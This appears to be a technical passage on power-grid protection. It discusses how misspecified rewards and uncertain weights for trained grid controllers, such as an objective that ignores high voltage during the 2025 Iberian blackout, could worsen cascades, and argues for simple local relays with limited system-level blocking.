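Training also can't supply information that a relay lacks when it has to act. In the three-line example, a relay that measures 120 megawatts doesn't know whether anyone will disconnect customers. Suppose someone does so in time with probability q. Waiting then saves 210 megawatts; otherwise the overload damages the line, a loss that counts as much as 50 megawatts. Waiting is better if

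210·q > 50·(1 − q)

which means that q must be above about 19 per cent. The best rule for the relay therefore depends on how reliable the rest of the system is. If a utility trains a relay in a simulation where load shedding always works, and then installs it on a grid without load shedding, the relay will wait for help that never comes.

The objective that Hines and Talukdar gave their agents shows how much a reward can leave out. They solved for the best actions directly, without learning, but a designer could train a controller on nearly the same expression with its sign reversed:

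R = −C − c_I·Σ max(|I| − I_max, 0) − c_V·Σ max(V_min − |V|, 0)

Here C is the cost of disconnecting customers and adjusting generators. The other two terms penalize currents above their limits and voltages below theirs. The weights c_I and c_V set how much each violation matters.

The reward has no penalty for high voltage. If the grid is at 110 per cent of its nominal voltage and the lower limit is 95 per cent, the last term is zero. On the Iberian grid on 28 April 2025, with voltage rising and no line overloaded, the reward would have been at its maximum if the controller had done nothing. Hines and Talukdar limit the voltage settings of generators, but a generator can stay within its limits while voltage rises elsewhere. Their objective suits the overloads they were studying, but it would be misspecified for the Iberian blackout.

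The weights are uncertain too. Hines and Talukdar give a typical range for c_I of $1 million to $10 billion per unit of excess current, where one unit is a reference current for the grid. They value the most important load at $10,000 per megawatt. How much of that load a trained controller would disconnect therefore depends on the c_I its designer chose. Ignoring their discount on later time steps, an excess of 0.01 units would justify disconnecting 1 megawatt at the bottom of the range and 10,000 megawatts at the top.

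Rewards for switching lines have a further difficulty, because more connections don't always improve a network. Wolpert and Tumer describe six drivers travelling between two towns by two routes, each with a travel cost of 83. After a road is added linking the routes, drivers who each choose their own best route end up with a travel cost of 92. Power doesn't choose its path as drivers do, but Guo and colleagues also found that switching off a few lines could make their test grid more robust. A reward for keeping as many lines as possible in service would discourage a controller from learning to do so.

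### When the grid's own score is wrong

The agreement condition guarantees only that local actions serve G, the score for the whole grid. If G leaves out high voltage, a controller that meets the condition will still let the voltage rise. Making every relay agree with G could even make matters worse, because they would all share the same omission and it could affect every line at once, whereas a bad setting on one relay may affect only one line.

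*Topological Analysis and Mitigation Strategies for Cascading Failures in Power Grid Networks* (2012) cites earlier research in which other sensible attempts to reduce cascades sometimes had harmful effects in models. Hines and Talukdar also warn that emergency schemes with fixed responses can enlarge a blackout.

A simple local rule is also easier to verify than a controller that responds to the state of every line. A grid with 186 lines, each in or out of service, has about 10⁵⁶ possible combinations, even ignoring load and voltage. An engineer can test only a tiny fraction of them, and a proof such as the one by Guo and colleagues covers the rest only if its assumptions hold.

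This is a strong argument for keeping simple relays against short circuits, where local and system aims usually agree and there is no time to consult anyone. It is weaker for zone 3 trips on load, because verifying that the Sammis relay followed its rule would not have kept the line in service. For these trips, a modest system-level scheme could help without taking full control. For example, it could block a zone 3 relay for up to ten minutes after a particular line trips, but never block zone 1. If the scheme's objective proved wrong, the line would lose some backup for up to ten minutes but keep its fastest protection.
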